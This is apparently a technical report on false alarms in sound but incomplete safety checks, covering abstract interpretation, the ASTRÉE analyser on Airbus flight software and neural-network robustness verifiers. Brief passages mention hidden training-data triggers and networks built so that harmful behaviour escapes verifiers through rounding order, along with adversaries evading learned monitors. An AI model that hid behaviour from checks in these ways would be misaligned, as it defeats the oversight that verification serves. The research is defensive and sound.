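# The cost of false alarms in sound but incomplete safety checks on models

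## What sound, complete and conservative mean

A safety check examines a program, a trained model or a record of what either has done, and passes it or raises an alarm. In computer science, a check is sound if it never passes a system that contains a violation, meaning behaviour that breaks the property the check is meant to enforce. A check is complete if it passes every safe system. The theory behind many sound program analysers dates from the late 1970s, and researchers have since built sound checks for flight-control software and neural networks. These checks miss no violation of the stated kind, but most are incomplete, so they also raise false alarms, and somebody has to find out which alarms are real. Engineers, doctors and pilots had to deal with false alarms, and with the risk that people stop heeding alarms, long before anyone monitored AI systems.

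### Four possible outcomes

*Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2007) gives a small example of how a checker that reads a program's text can raise a false alarm about division by zero. If a condition holds, the program sets X to 0 and Y to 1; otherwise it sets X to 1 and Y to 0. Then it computes 1/(X − Y). The divisor is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the program is safe. But if the checker keeps only the range of each variable, it has X and Y each between 0 and 1, which puts X − Y between −1 and 1. That range includes zero, so the checker raises an alarm about a division by zero that cannot happen.

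If the second branch is changed to set both variables to 1, the checker raises the same alarm, and this time the alarm is correct. A tester who ran the changed program only with the condition true would see a divisor of −1 and pass the program, missing a real error rather than raising a false alarm.

| | Program can divide by zero | Program cannot divide by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True alarm | False alarm (false positive) |
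| No alarm | Missed violation (false negative) | Correct pass |

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove, before use, that a program or model has some property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe verifiers for neural networks as returning "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the system has the property whenever the result is "true", and complete if the result is "true" whenever the system has the property. "Unknown" counts as an alarm here, since the user has no proof and must treat the system as possibly unsafe. A false alarm from a sound verifier is therefore a failure to prove a property that the system does have.

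Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that flags every program is sound, and one that passes every program is complete. Szász and colleagues note a more realistic example of a complete method, which searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none. It is complete because the search cannot find a counterexample that doesn't exist, but a failed search doesn't guarantee that the network is safe.

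Research on bug-finding often swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Smaragdakis, in the slides *From Soundiness to Soundness*, attributes the confusion to the different claims that tools make. An analysis is sound when its claim implies the truth. A verifier's claim is that the program has no errors, so soundness means missing none. A bug-finder's claim is that a particular error is real, so soundness means reporting only real ones. Smaragdakis therefore writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". Kalhauge warns students about the same reversal in *Introduction*, a set of lecture notes on program analysis. From here on, this report follows the verifier's usage for every kind of tool, so "sound" means no missed violations and "complete" means no false alarms.

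### Why no general method has both

For programs in ordinary languages, no automatic method can be sound, complete and certain to finish. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

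The division checker illustrates the proof. Suppose a perfect one existed, always finishing and always correct. For any program A and any input, we could write a program T that runs A on that input and then computes 1/0 if A stops. (T halts A just before any zero division of A's own.) T can divide by zero exactly when A stops, so running the perfect checker on T would determine whether A stops on that input.

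But no procedure can settle that for every program. Kalhauge gives the standard argument in a few lines of code. Suppose a function called does_halt could correctly report whether any program halts. Now consider a program that calls does_halt on itself and keeps looping for as long as the result is "yes". The program runs forever if the result is "yes" and stops at once if it is "no", so either result is wrong. Therefore does_halt cannot exist, and neither can the perfect division checker. The same argument applies with "delete the log files" in place of 1/0.

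No real tool can always finish, catch every error and avoid false alarms. A tool could run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, raising an alarm only when it saw a division by zero. It would never be wrong, but on a safe program it might never finish. Ordinary testing finishes but misses errors. Tools built on abstract interpretation, a theory of safe approximation, finish and catch every error, but they raise false alarms. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues add in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that every such tool fails on infinitely many programs and succeeds on infinitely many others.

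So the theorem does not make a false alarm inevitable for any particular program. In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues report no false alarms on control programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, with the longest run taking just under twelve hours. They achieved this by restricting the analyser to a subset of C without dynamic memory allocation or unbounded recursion, and by fitting it to the kind of arithmetic that control software uses.

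### Neural networks: decidable but expensive

Rice's theorem does not apply to a plain feed-forward neural network, because such a network performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps and then stops. In the common kind built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two states, and n units have at most 2ⁿ combinations of states. Within each combination the network is linear, and standard methods can determine whether it can violate a linear property. Checking every combination this way is sound and complete, and it always finishes.

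Checking every combination is also infeasible for large n. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Even so, their solver could ignore many of the units, and it proved several properties of these networks.

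Some other questions about networks are harder. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that deciding whether a network contains a hidden trigger, planted through its training data, is one level above certifying robustness in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that whether any input produces a given output is undecidable for idealised versions that accept inputs of any length. The question becomes decidable if the input length is limited or if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, but they still call sound and complete checking of fixed-bit transformers "practically intractable". Avoiding Rice's theorem also requires a limit on how long the system runs. *Iterated Narrow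 Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide becomes as powerful as a general computer when it runs in a loop on its own output.

In practice, developers of network verifiers face much the same choice as developers of program analysers, except that the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than impossibility. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that a complete verifier needs a search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one uses an approximation that needs less computation.

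### What a soundness claim depends on

A proof of soundness applies only to a stated property, a model of the system and a set of assumptions about its surroundings. For example, a checker that is sound for division by zero may still miss numbers that grow too large for memory.

Assumptions about a program's surroundings can matter as much. ASTRÉE takes as given the permitted range that a configuration file lists for each sensor reading. If the file gives a range of 1 to 100 and the program divides by the reading, the analyser correctly passes the program, but the program still crashes if a broken sensor delivers 0.

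The model of the system can also be inaccurate. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse neural networks in exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks use rounded numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. In double precision, rounding down and working from left to right, it is 0, so a program that divides by this sum is safe in exact arithmetic but divides by zero when it runs. The same researchers built networks whose harmful behaviour appears only when the arithmetic is done in a particular order or at a particular precision. Every verifier they tested was sound for the exact-arithmetic version of these networks but failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed version.

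Some gaps are deliberate. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program-analysis researchers published in Communications of the ACM, states that they know of no realistic whole-program tool that avoids purposely unsound choices. A typical JavaScript analyser treats the eval command, which runs text as code, as if it did nothing unless the text is known in advance. A sound analyser would have to assume that eval could do anything, which would make the results too vague to use. The ASTRÉE results are consistent with this because ASTRÉE excludes the awkward language features. The word "sound" in a product description therefore tells a buyer little without the list of exclusions.

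### False-positive rate and precision

People use "false positives" to refer to two different numbers. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that a check flags, and precision is the share of alarms that are real violations. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases checked | 1,000,000 |
| Violations among them | 100 |
| Safe cases | 999,900 |
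| Violations flagged | 90 |
| Violations missed | 10 |
| Safe cases flagged (false alarms) | 8,910 |
| All alarms | 9,000 |
| False-negative rate | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | 8,910 / 999,900 = 0.89% |
| Precision | 90 / 9,000 = 1% |

This check flags fewer than one safe case in a hundred, yet 99% of its alarms are false because violations are rare. Reports of "99% false positives" nearly always refer to the share of alarms that are false. The best-known example is the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. The figure comes from one of the 21 people interviewed, a lead analyst describing the alarms that the team generates. In a separate survey for the study, one respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found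 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. None of these figures measures the fraction of harmless network traffic that set off an alarm.

A low false-positive rate can still create a lot of work. Cousot gives the example of a program with 500,000 places where an alarm could arise. Alarms at 1% of them would total 5,000, too many to check by hand.

### True alarms that nobody acts on

The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also distinguished false alarms from what one of them called benign triggers, where the alarm's condition holds but the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore it. The researchers attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers. One interviewee described a rule that correctly detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java but fires constantly because many companies knowingly run them. Another rule looks for database commands used in break-ins, such as "drop table",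 and fires whenever one customer sells a piece of furniture with that name.

If the property is "no vulnerable Java", the first alarm is true but unimportant. If the property is "no break-in through the database", the second is false. Some of the analysts' benign triggers are harder to classify. For example, an alarm on legitimate activity that looks exactly like malware is false if the property is "no malware" but true if it is "no traffic of this pattern". The distinction matters because a better check removes false alarms, but removing true alarms that nobody wants requires changing the property or the list of accepted exceptions.

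### Verifiers, monitors and detectors

A verifier works before use and tries to cover every possible behaviour. A monitor examines behaviour while the system runs, or from its records afterwards, which is far easier for some properties. For example, a monitor that tests each divisor for zero just before the division is both sound and complete, because it doesn't have to predict anything. Monitoring is harder when it requires prediction. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no method can always determine at runtime whether an action will cause harm.

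A detector is a statistical or learned classifier that scores each case and flags those above a threshold. Many monitors of AI systems contain one, such as an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activity. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more safe cases. A check tuned to miss fewer violations in exchange for more false alarms is conservative, whether or not anyone has proved it sound.

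A learned detector tuned to miss few violations has no soundness guarantee. If it flags all 1,000 violations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even that bound holds only if later violations resemble the test cases, which an adversary will try to prevent. Agarwal (2026) shows that finite observations cannot in general certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also reports this result. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time whether it comes from a failed proof in a sound check or a high score from a learned detector.

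## How program analysers come to report errors that cannot happen

ASTRÉE and many other sound analysers are based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in a 1977 paper. Such an analyser carries a description of many possible situations through the program and checks each risky operation against it, rather than running the program on one input at a time. Because the description has to cover everything that can happen, it usually also includes some situations that can't, and these produce the false alarms.

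### Describing many states at once

A concrete state is a place in the program together with the value of every variable at that moment. An exact analysis would need the set of all states the program can reach, which is usually too large to list or impossible to compute. An abstract domain is a collection of simpler descriptions of sets of states that a computer can store. In the interval domain, for example, a description gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

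Two maps connect states and descriptions. Abstraction, written α, turns a set of states into the tightest description that covers it. Concretisation, written γ, turns a description into the set of all states it covers. For a single whole-number variable, α turns {1, 3, 8} into [1, 8], and γ turns [1, 8] into the eight numbers from 1 to 8. Applying α and then γ has added five values that the program never produces.

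The analyser also needs an abstract version of every instruction. Let f be the effect of an instruction on sets of states, and f♯ its abstract version. Then f♯ is sound if, for every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

If an instruction runs on any state covered by the analyser's description before the instruction, the description after it must cover the result. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) state this condition for ASTRÉE in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*. When the analyser meets the condition for every instruction, an operation that it passes cannot fail. But the condition does not limit how many extra states the new description may cover.

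### A false alarm from a lost relation

Suppose x is a whole number between 0 and 10, and a program runs these two lines:

```
y = x
z = 1 / (x − y + 1)
```

Suppose a program sets y equal to x, an integer from 0 to 10, and then divides by x − y + 1. The divisor is always 1. An interval analyser records that x and y are each in [0, 10], but not that they are equal. It therefore puts x − y in [−10, 10] and the divisor in [−9, 11], and raises an alarm because that range includes zero. The program can produce only 11 pairs of values for x and y, but the two intervals allow 121. Ten of the extra pairs, such as x = 3 and y = 4, would make the divisor zero.

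A relational domain, which also stores facts linking variables, removes this alarm. If the analyser keeps bounds on x − y, it records after the first line that the difference is 0, so the divisor is 1.

More precise domains take more computation. Intervals need two bounds per variable, while bounds on differences need one for every ordered pair of variables. ASTRÉE uses the octagon domain, which bounds the sums and differences of pairs. The octagon domain's memory use grows with the square of the number of variables, and its running time grows with the cube. The polyhedron domain is more precise because it allows any linear inequality, but the computation it needs grows exponentially. For 10,000 variables, intervals need 20,000 bounds. A single octagon would need about 200 million, and making them consistent would take on the order of a trillion steps.

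Blanchet and colleagues limited the computation by applying octagons only to small groups of variables that appear together in the code. On one large program their analyser built 2,600 groups averaging four variables each, and a four-variable octagon has at most 32 bounds. Only 400 of the groups improved the results. Reusing a list of helpful groups from an earlier run cut the analysis of their largest program from 100 minutes to 40.

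Simplifying an expression sometimes takes less computation than adding a new set of bounds. Cousot and colleagues describe a domain that stores formulas, so that after Z = X it can simplify Y = X − Z to Y = 0. Simplifying also helps with x − 0.2x when x is in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gives [−0.2, 1], but rewriting the expression as 0.8x gives the correct range, [0, 0.8]. Similarly, interval bounds on neural networks become too loose because they drop the relations between units.

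Bounds on a difference don't always help. In this report's first division example, X − Y is −1 on one branch and 1 on the other, so even the tightest interval for the difference includes zero. Here the analyser has to keep the two branches separate until after the division, a technique called trace partitioning. This takes longer because the analyser goes through the following code once for each branch.

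### Loops and widening

To analyse a loop, an analyser needs an invariant, a description that holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop. The exact invariant is the least fixpoint, the smallest set of states that contains the starting states and gains nothing from another pass through the loop. The analyser can look for it by beginning with the starting states and adding the results of each pass until nothing changes. If the analyser represents values as intervals, this may take as many passes as the loop itself makes, or never finish.

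Cousot and Cousot's solution was widening. When a bound grows from one pass to the next, the analyser replaces it with a much larger one, in the simplest version infinity. This guarantees that the search ends, but it can overshoot. Consider this loop, ignoring the limits on the size of numbers in memory:

```
i = 0
while i ≠ 10:
    r = 1 / (20 − i)
    i = i + 1
```

At the division, i is never more than 9, so the program is safe. The analyser starts with i in [0, 0], and after one pass it has [0, 1]. The upper bound has grown, so widening raises it to infinity. Another pass changes nothing, so the analyser stops. But the range from 0 to infinity includes 20, so the analyser raises a false alarm about the division.

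Analysers often follow widening with narrowing, which runs the loop body again from the oversized description and keeps any tighter bounds. Narrowing fails here because the condition i ≠ 10 removes one number from the middle of the range, and an interval cannot have a hole. If the programmer had written i < 10, the condition would have cut the range to [0, 9] and there would be no alarm, although the two loops do the same thing.

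The interval domain can express the right answer for both versions. If the analyser started from [0, 10], the condition i ≠ 10 would remove the endpoint, the addition would give [1, 10], and putting back the initial 0 would give [0, 10] again. So the search causes the false alarm, not the domain. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) reports one researcher's argument that such methods are hard to control because widening can miss invariants that the domain could express, and seemingly irrelevant changes to a program can alter the outcome.

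Several techniques make widening less coarse. ASTRÉE can make a number of ordinary passes first, which would solve this example after about ten. It can also raise the bound through a list of thresholds instead of straight to infinity. In the loop above, only a threshold of exactly 10 would work, because from 15 the next pass would reach 16. The exact threshold matters less for updates such as x = 0.5x + 10, which are common in control software. Starting from 0, x never exceeds 20, but simple widening sends the bound to infinity and causes a false overflow alarm. Any threshold of 20 or more stops the bound from growing. If x is at most 32, for example, its next value is at most 26.

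### When an analysis loses nothing

An abstract domain is complete for an instruction or program f if, for every set of states S,

α(f(S)) = α(f(γ(α(S)))).

The left side describes the result of running the program on the exact states. The right side describes the result of running it on every state covered by a description of the exact states. When the two sides are equal, the extra states have not changed the description of the result.

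Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari developed a general theory of how to make domains complete in a 2000 paper. Its forerunner, *Complete abstract interpretations made constructive* (Ranzato, 1998), gives explicit constructions for a domain's smallest complete extension and largest complete simplification. Neither construction removes false alarms without drawbacks. The domain of all possible sets of states is complete for every program, but nobody can carry out the exact analysis it requires, and a complete extension may have to be nearly as detailed. A domain whose only description is "any value" is also complete, but an analyser using it would flag every division.

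A guarantee of no false alarms also requires that the domain can express the property being checked. Intervals can express "x is at least 0" but not "x is not 0", because the tightest interval around all the non-zero numbers includes zero.

Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations*, prove that a domain is complete on all inputs for only a severely limited class of programs. They therefore introduce local completeness, which requires the completeness equation to hold only for a given set of inputs.

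Their example is a program that computes an absolute value. If the input is either −7 or 7, the output is always 7. An interval analyser replaces the two inputs with the range [−7, 7] and concludes that the output is in [0, 7]. If it is checking that the output is positive, it raises a false alarm because that range includes 0. If all the inputs have the same sign, say 3 and 7, the analyser finds the exact range of outputs and raises no alarm. The program and the abstract domain are the same in both cases, so whether there is a false alarm also depends on the inputs.

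How the programmer wrote the code also matters, because an analyser works through it instruction by instruction. For example, intervals are complete for the ReLU function as a whole, but not for the test "is x at least 0?" inside it. If x can be −1 or 1, only 1 passes the test, but the interval calculation gives [0, 1]. This loss of precision disappears by the end of the function, but it might not in a longer program if a division came straight after the test.

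Bruni and colleagues also designed a logic that helps tell true alarms from false ones. When its rules succeed, they produce a subset of the program's reachable states that has the same abstraction as the full set. If the domain can express a property, the program violates it exactly when this subset contains a violation.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that for any non-trivial domain and any non-empty set of inputs, no algorithm can list all and only the locally complete programs, which are those on which an analyser is exact for those inputs. They also show that an algorithm can list enough of these programs to represent every behaviour found in the class. This suggests that rewriting code may remove some false alarms, but it gives programmers no general way to recognise which version an analyser will handle exactly.

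### ASTRÉE on Airbus code

A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started work on ASTRÉE in November 2001. The main program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the same length for the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340. Programs of this kind repeat one loop for as long as the system runs. In each pass, they read the inputs, compute, write the outputs and wait for the next clock tick.

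The analyser the team started from raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. To find out why, they chose a program from the same family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm was false. They traced each alarm in a sample back to the point where the analyser had lost information, changed the analyser, and ran it again. The cause could be an imprecise abstract instruction, an imprecise widening, or a fact no existing domain could express. A single cause often accounted for dozens or hundreds of alarms, because an inflated range spreads to all the code that uses it.

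The starting analyser already combined intervals with a clock domain. Intervals alone cause many false alarms about counters of external events, because widening raises the counters' upper bounds until they seem to overflow. But a counter grows by at most one per clock tick, and the system runs for a limited time. The clock domain therefore bounds each variable relative to the number of ticks. Airbus engineers later set the maximum running time for one of their programs at 3.6 million ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds.

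The team needed new domains to remove some of the causes of the 1,200 alarms. One cause was code that stores the result of a test in a Boolean variable, such as B = (X = 0), and later divides by X if B is false. Separate ranges for B and X don't show that the division is safe. A decision tree does, because it keeps one range of X for each value of B, but its size can double with every Boolean added. Groups of up to 36 Booleans made the analysis far too slow, and the team found that it was fast and precise with a limit of three.

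Digital filters needed the most original domain. A typical filter computes each new value from the two previous ones and an input, for example 1.5 times the last value minus 0.7 times the one before, plus an input between −1 and 1. This filter is stable, but interval arithmetic cannot show this. If both previous values are between −M and M, it puts the new one between −(2.2M + 1) and 2.2M + 1, so the range more than doubles on every pass, and widening sends it to infinity. Blanchet and colleagues proved that updates of this kind keep successive pairs of values inside a suitable ellipse. Their formula gives a bound of about 13.8 for this example, assuming exact arithmetic and a starting pair inside the ellipse. The actual domain also has to allow for rounding errors.

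These two domains, together with octagons and other refinements, reduced the 1,200 false alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. According to the project's page, by November 2003 ASTRÉE could automatically prove in 80 minutes that the A340 program had no run-time errors. Airbus then used it on the A380's flight-control software before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

### The last alarms

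Delmas and Souyris describe in *Astrée* how Airbus engineers used the finished tool on another control program of about 200,000 lines. The first analysis took about six hours and produced 467 alarms. Even a few alarms would have been a problem, because the engineers wanted a proof and so had to investigate every one. They could not set aside an alarm that looked harmless, because ASTRÉE assumes that the program stops after certain errors, so one true alarm can hide others. For example, if a program computes 1/X twice in a row, ASTRÉE flags only the first division.

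Many of the 467 alarms came from one short routine. The analyser's ranges grew by a factor of about 200 between the routine's input and output, and a second pass took them to the largest number the computer can store. No setting available to the engineers helped. They extracted the routine into a small test program and sent it to the ASTRÉE team, who found that the analyser was widening too often. The team supplied a new version with an option to widen half as often, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

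The next cause was a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between neighbouring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1. But the analyser had merged the possible positions in the table, which lost the information that the two entries were neighbours, so its computed range for the difference included zero. The engineers fixed this themselves by inserting an instruction to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms.

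Some of these alarms were true. One piece of code checked that two hardware inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the hardware could change the inputs between the check and the division. Souyris and Delmas describe another in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, where the code relied on a conversion between number types that the C standard leaves to each compiler. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010) later wrote in *Astrée* that the number of false alarms on this program fell from 467 to zero, but the starting figure is slightly too high because at least two of the 467 were real. To remove true alarms like these, engineers have to change the code or what they tell the analyser about its inputs, because a more precise analysis would still report them.

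### AstréeA and concurrent programs

The designers of the Airbus control programs fix the order of execution in advance. In a concurrent program, several threads share memory and can interrupt one another, so a sound analysis has to allow for every possible order of their steps. Miné's *AstréeA* describes a successor to ASTRÉE for avionics programs with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines of C.

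Checking every order in which the threads could run is impractical. AstréeA instead analyses each thread separately, along with a summary of what the other threads may write to shared memory. In the first prototype, the summary was a range of values for each variable and each thread, and the analyser assumed that any value in the range could appear at any moment. The analysis took a few tens of hours and raised a few tens of thousands of alarms.

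Miné then added more detailed summaries, including some that use the rules of the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which thread runs. Suppose a high-priority thread checks that a shared variable is not zero and then divides by it, while a lower-priority thread sometimes sets the variable to zero. The program could fail if the lower-priority thread ran between the check and the division. On a single processor core with strict priorities, this cannot happen unless the high-priority thread pauses between the two steps, so an analyser that ignores the scheduler raises a false alarm. On several cores, the alarm could be true.

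With these and other changes, the count fell to about a thousand. Miné expected it to fall further with more specialisation.

| Program | Lines of C | Alarms at first | Alarms after specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control program | 132,000 | 1,200 | 11, or 3 on some versions |
| Second Airbus control program | about 200,000 | 467 | 0 |
| Concurrent avionics programs | over 1.5 million | a few tens of thousands | about 1,000 |

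Even after all this work, AstréeA left about 0.7 alarms per thousand lines, roughly eight times the rate for the flight-control program, which had 11 alarms. There is no proof that the program is free of run-time errors until somebody has shown that each of the thousand alarms is false, though a thousand may be few for a program of that size.

### Does soundness have to mean many false alarms?

Miné writes that ASTRÉE disproved the view that sound, scalable analysers are too imprecise for verification. The Airbus results show that a sound analyser can reach zero false alarms on large programs in real use, but they are much weaker evidence of what to expect on other software. The ASTRÉE project's page gives the typical false-alarm rate of general-purpose analysers as 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that even at a rate of 5%, checking the alarms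 by hand for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) says that ASTRÉE itself accepts many C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently.

The restricted coding style and short loops of the Airbus programs helped a great deal. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because the coding style was the same when there were 1,200 false alarms. In some ways the code was also harder to analyse than usual. A tool had generated most of it, and the code stored test results in Booleans where a human programmer would have tested the condition directly. Blanchet and colleagues could not change any of this.

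Concentrating on one family of programs may have mattered more. In theory, any finite collection of programs has a domain that gives full precision, but somebody has to find it. Cousot and colleagues doubt that users or automatic methods could have found the ellipses. Even if a user supplied the correct range for a filter's output, the interval domain could not use it, because the next pass would appear to go outside that range. An automatic method that learns from failed proofs would have to invent both the ellipse and the algorithms for handling it.

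The results carry over to similar software. Extending ASTRÉE from aircraft to space software took limited effort, according to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*. Extending it to less similar software is harder. Delmas and Souyris also tried ASTRÉE on an avionics program that reformats data, at the edge of the family of programs it was built for. ASTRÉE raised few false alarms, but the engineers could not remove one of them with any available setting. That alarm disappeared only after the ASTRÉE team improved how two abstract domains exchange information.

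It is less clear how much expert help users need in the long run. Delmas and Souyris stress that engineers who were not specialists in program analysis reached zero alarms. But they also warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise again, and conclude that a dedicated tool needs a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship". Kästner and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that sells ASTRÉE, report that the settings rarely have to change as a program evolves. Both accounts could be true if most changes are small and a few introduce a new kind of calculation. An organisation that cannot get the analyser changed should expect some false alarms to remain. Many commercial tools avoid this problem by giving up soundness.

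A count of zero alarms can also depend on what users tell the analyser. Instructions to widen less often or to analyse cases separately are safe, because they change only the precision of the analysis. ASTRÉE also lets users state assumptions about the program, such as that a sine is between −1 and 1. It uses these without proof and flags one only if it can show that the assumption is always false. A wrong assumption could therefore remove a true alarm along with the false ones. Kästner and colleagues note that ASTRÉE lists all such assumptions in its report, so that engineers can check them again when the conditions of use change.

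## Why neural-network verifiers fail to prove true properties

Verifiers for neural networks use many of the same ideas as ASTRÉE. In one way a feed-forward network is easier to analyse than a control program, because it has no loops and so needs no widening. But it may contain millions of units whose values depend on one another. A verifier that tracks all these dependencies runs out of time or memory, but dropping some of them causes false alarms.

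### The robustness question

Most research in the field concerns robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose it gives an image x₀ the label c. The classifier is robust at x₀ within distance ε if it also gives the label c to every image x whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Writing s(x, j) for the score of label j on image x, this means that

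s(x, c) − s(x, j) > 0 for every j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, researchers often set ε to 2/255. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values may then move up or down by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. That allows up to 5³⁰⁷² different images, so nobody can test them all.

Finding the smallest possible difference between the scores can take exponential time, so many verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. If the lower bound is above zero, the verifier returns "proved". Most verifiers also search for an image that gets a different label, and return any they find as a counterexample. If the bound is zero or below and the search finds nothing, the verifier returns "unknown".

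An "unknown" result still counts as an alarm. The alarm is false if the classifier is robust at the image being checked and true if the search missed a counterexample, but the result alone doesn't show which.

### Intervals

The simplest way to get a bound is interval bound propagation, which *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defines operation by operation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. If a layer computes z = Wx + b and the ranges of its inputs have centres m and half-widths r, then the ranges of its outputs have centres Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

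Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network, but as in program analysis, it loses every relation between values. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that is their sum. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it is never more than 1. Interval propagation puts each hidden unit in [0, 1] and therefore the output in [0, 2]. The output could reach 2 only if both units were 1 at once, but at least one of them is always 0.

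### Triangles and lines

A better method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit is stable, meaning that it acts as a simple linear function over the whole range, and nothing is lost. Otherwise its graph has a bend at zero. The smallest convex region that contains the bent graph is a triangle, which these inequalities describe for the output h:

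h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the tiny network, the third inequality gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives an upper bound of 1, which is the true maximum.

Now suppose a larger network computes the same sum again with two separate units and subtracts the second sum from the first, so its output is always 0. The triangles still allow a unit in the first copy and the matching unit in the second to have different outputs for the same input. When x is 0, they allow ½ for each unit in the first copy and 0 for each in the second, which makes the output 1. If the property is "the output is below 0.5", the verifier returns "unknown", which is a false alarm.

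Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is at least 0, ReLU(x) is exactly x and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so both copies equal x and the difference is 0. The same reasoning works when x is at most 0. Splitting helps much less with intervals. On a piece of width w, intervals still only bound the output between −w and w, so no number of splits would prove that it is exactly 0.

Finding the best bound that the triangles allow means solving a large optimisation problem for each unit. CROWN and DeepPoly are faster methods that keep only one line above and one line below each ReLU. They work backwards from the output, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. To get an upper bound, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. It replaces each unit with its upper line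 if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a weighted sum of values from the layer before. The verifier repeats this until only the inputs remain, when the maximum is easy to find.

The upper bound on the output depends on the choice of lower lines. In the example with two copies, let the lower lines for the second copy be αx and −βx, with slopes α and β between 0 and 1. The upper bound is then 1 + (β − α)x. This equals 1 if α and β are equal, but reaches 2 if α is 1 and β is 0. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound. It cannot get below 1 here, because an output of 1 is possible within the triangles.

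Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the verifier constructs each unit's triangle from l and u, which depend on the bounds in earlier layers. The triangle's area is |l|u/2, so if loose bounds in earlier layers double both l and u, the area quadruples.

### How much the relaxations lose

Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including CROWN and DeepPoly, can never do better than the best convex relaxation that treats each layer's non-linear step separately, which for ReLU networks is the triangle relaxation. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute that best relaxation exactly, to see whether faster methods were falling short of it or whether the relaxation itself was too loose.

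Some of their tests used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 100 units each. The table shows results for ε = 0.1 after two kinds of training. Every figure is a percentage of test images and includes those that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

| | Trained against attacks | Trained for easy proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 3.33 | 4.09 |
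| Wrong under attack | 15.86 | 13.39 |
| Not proved by an exact solver with a one-hour limit | 34.37 | 14.45 |
| Not proved by the best layer-by-layer relaxation | 61.59 | 17.24 |
| Not proved by a fast relaxation | 71.34 | 18.32 |

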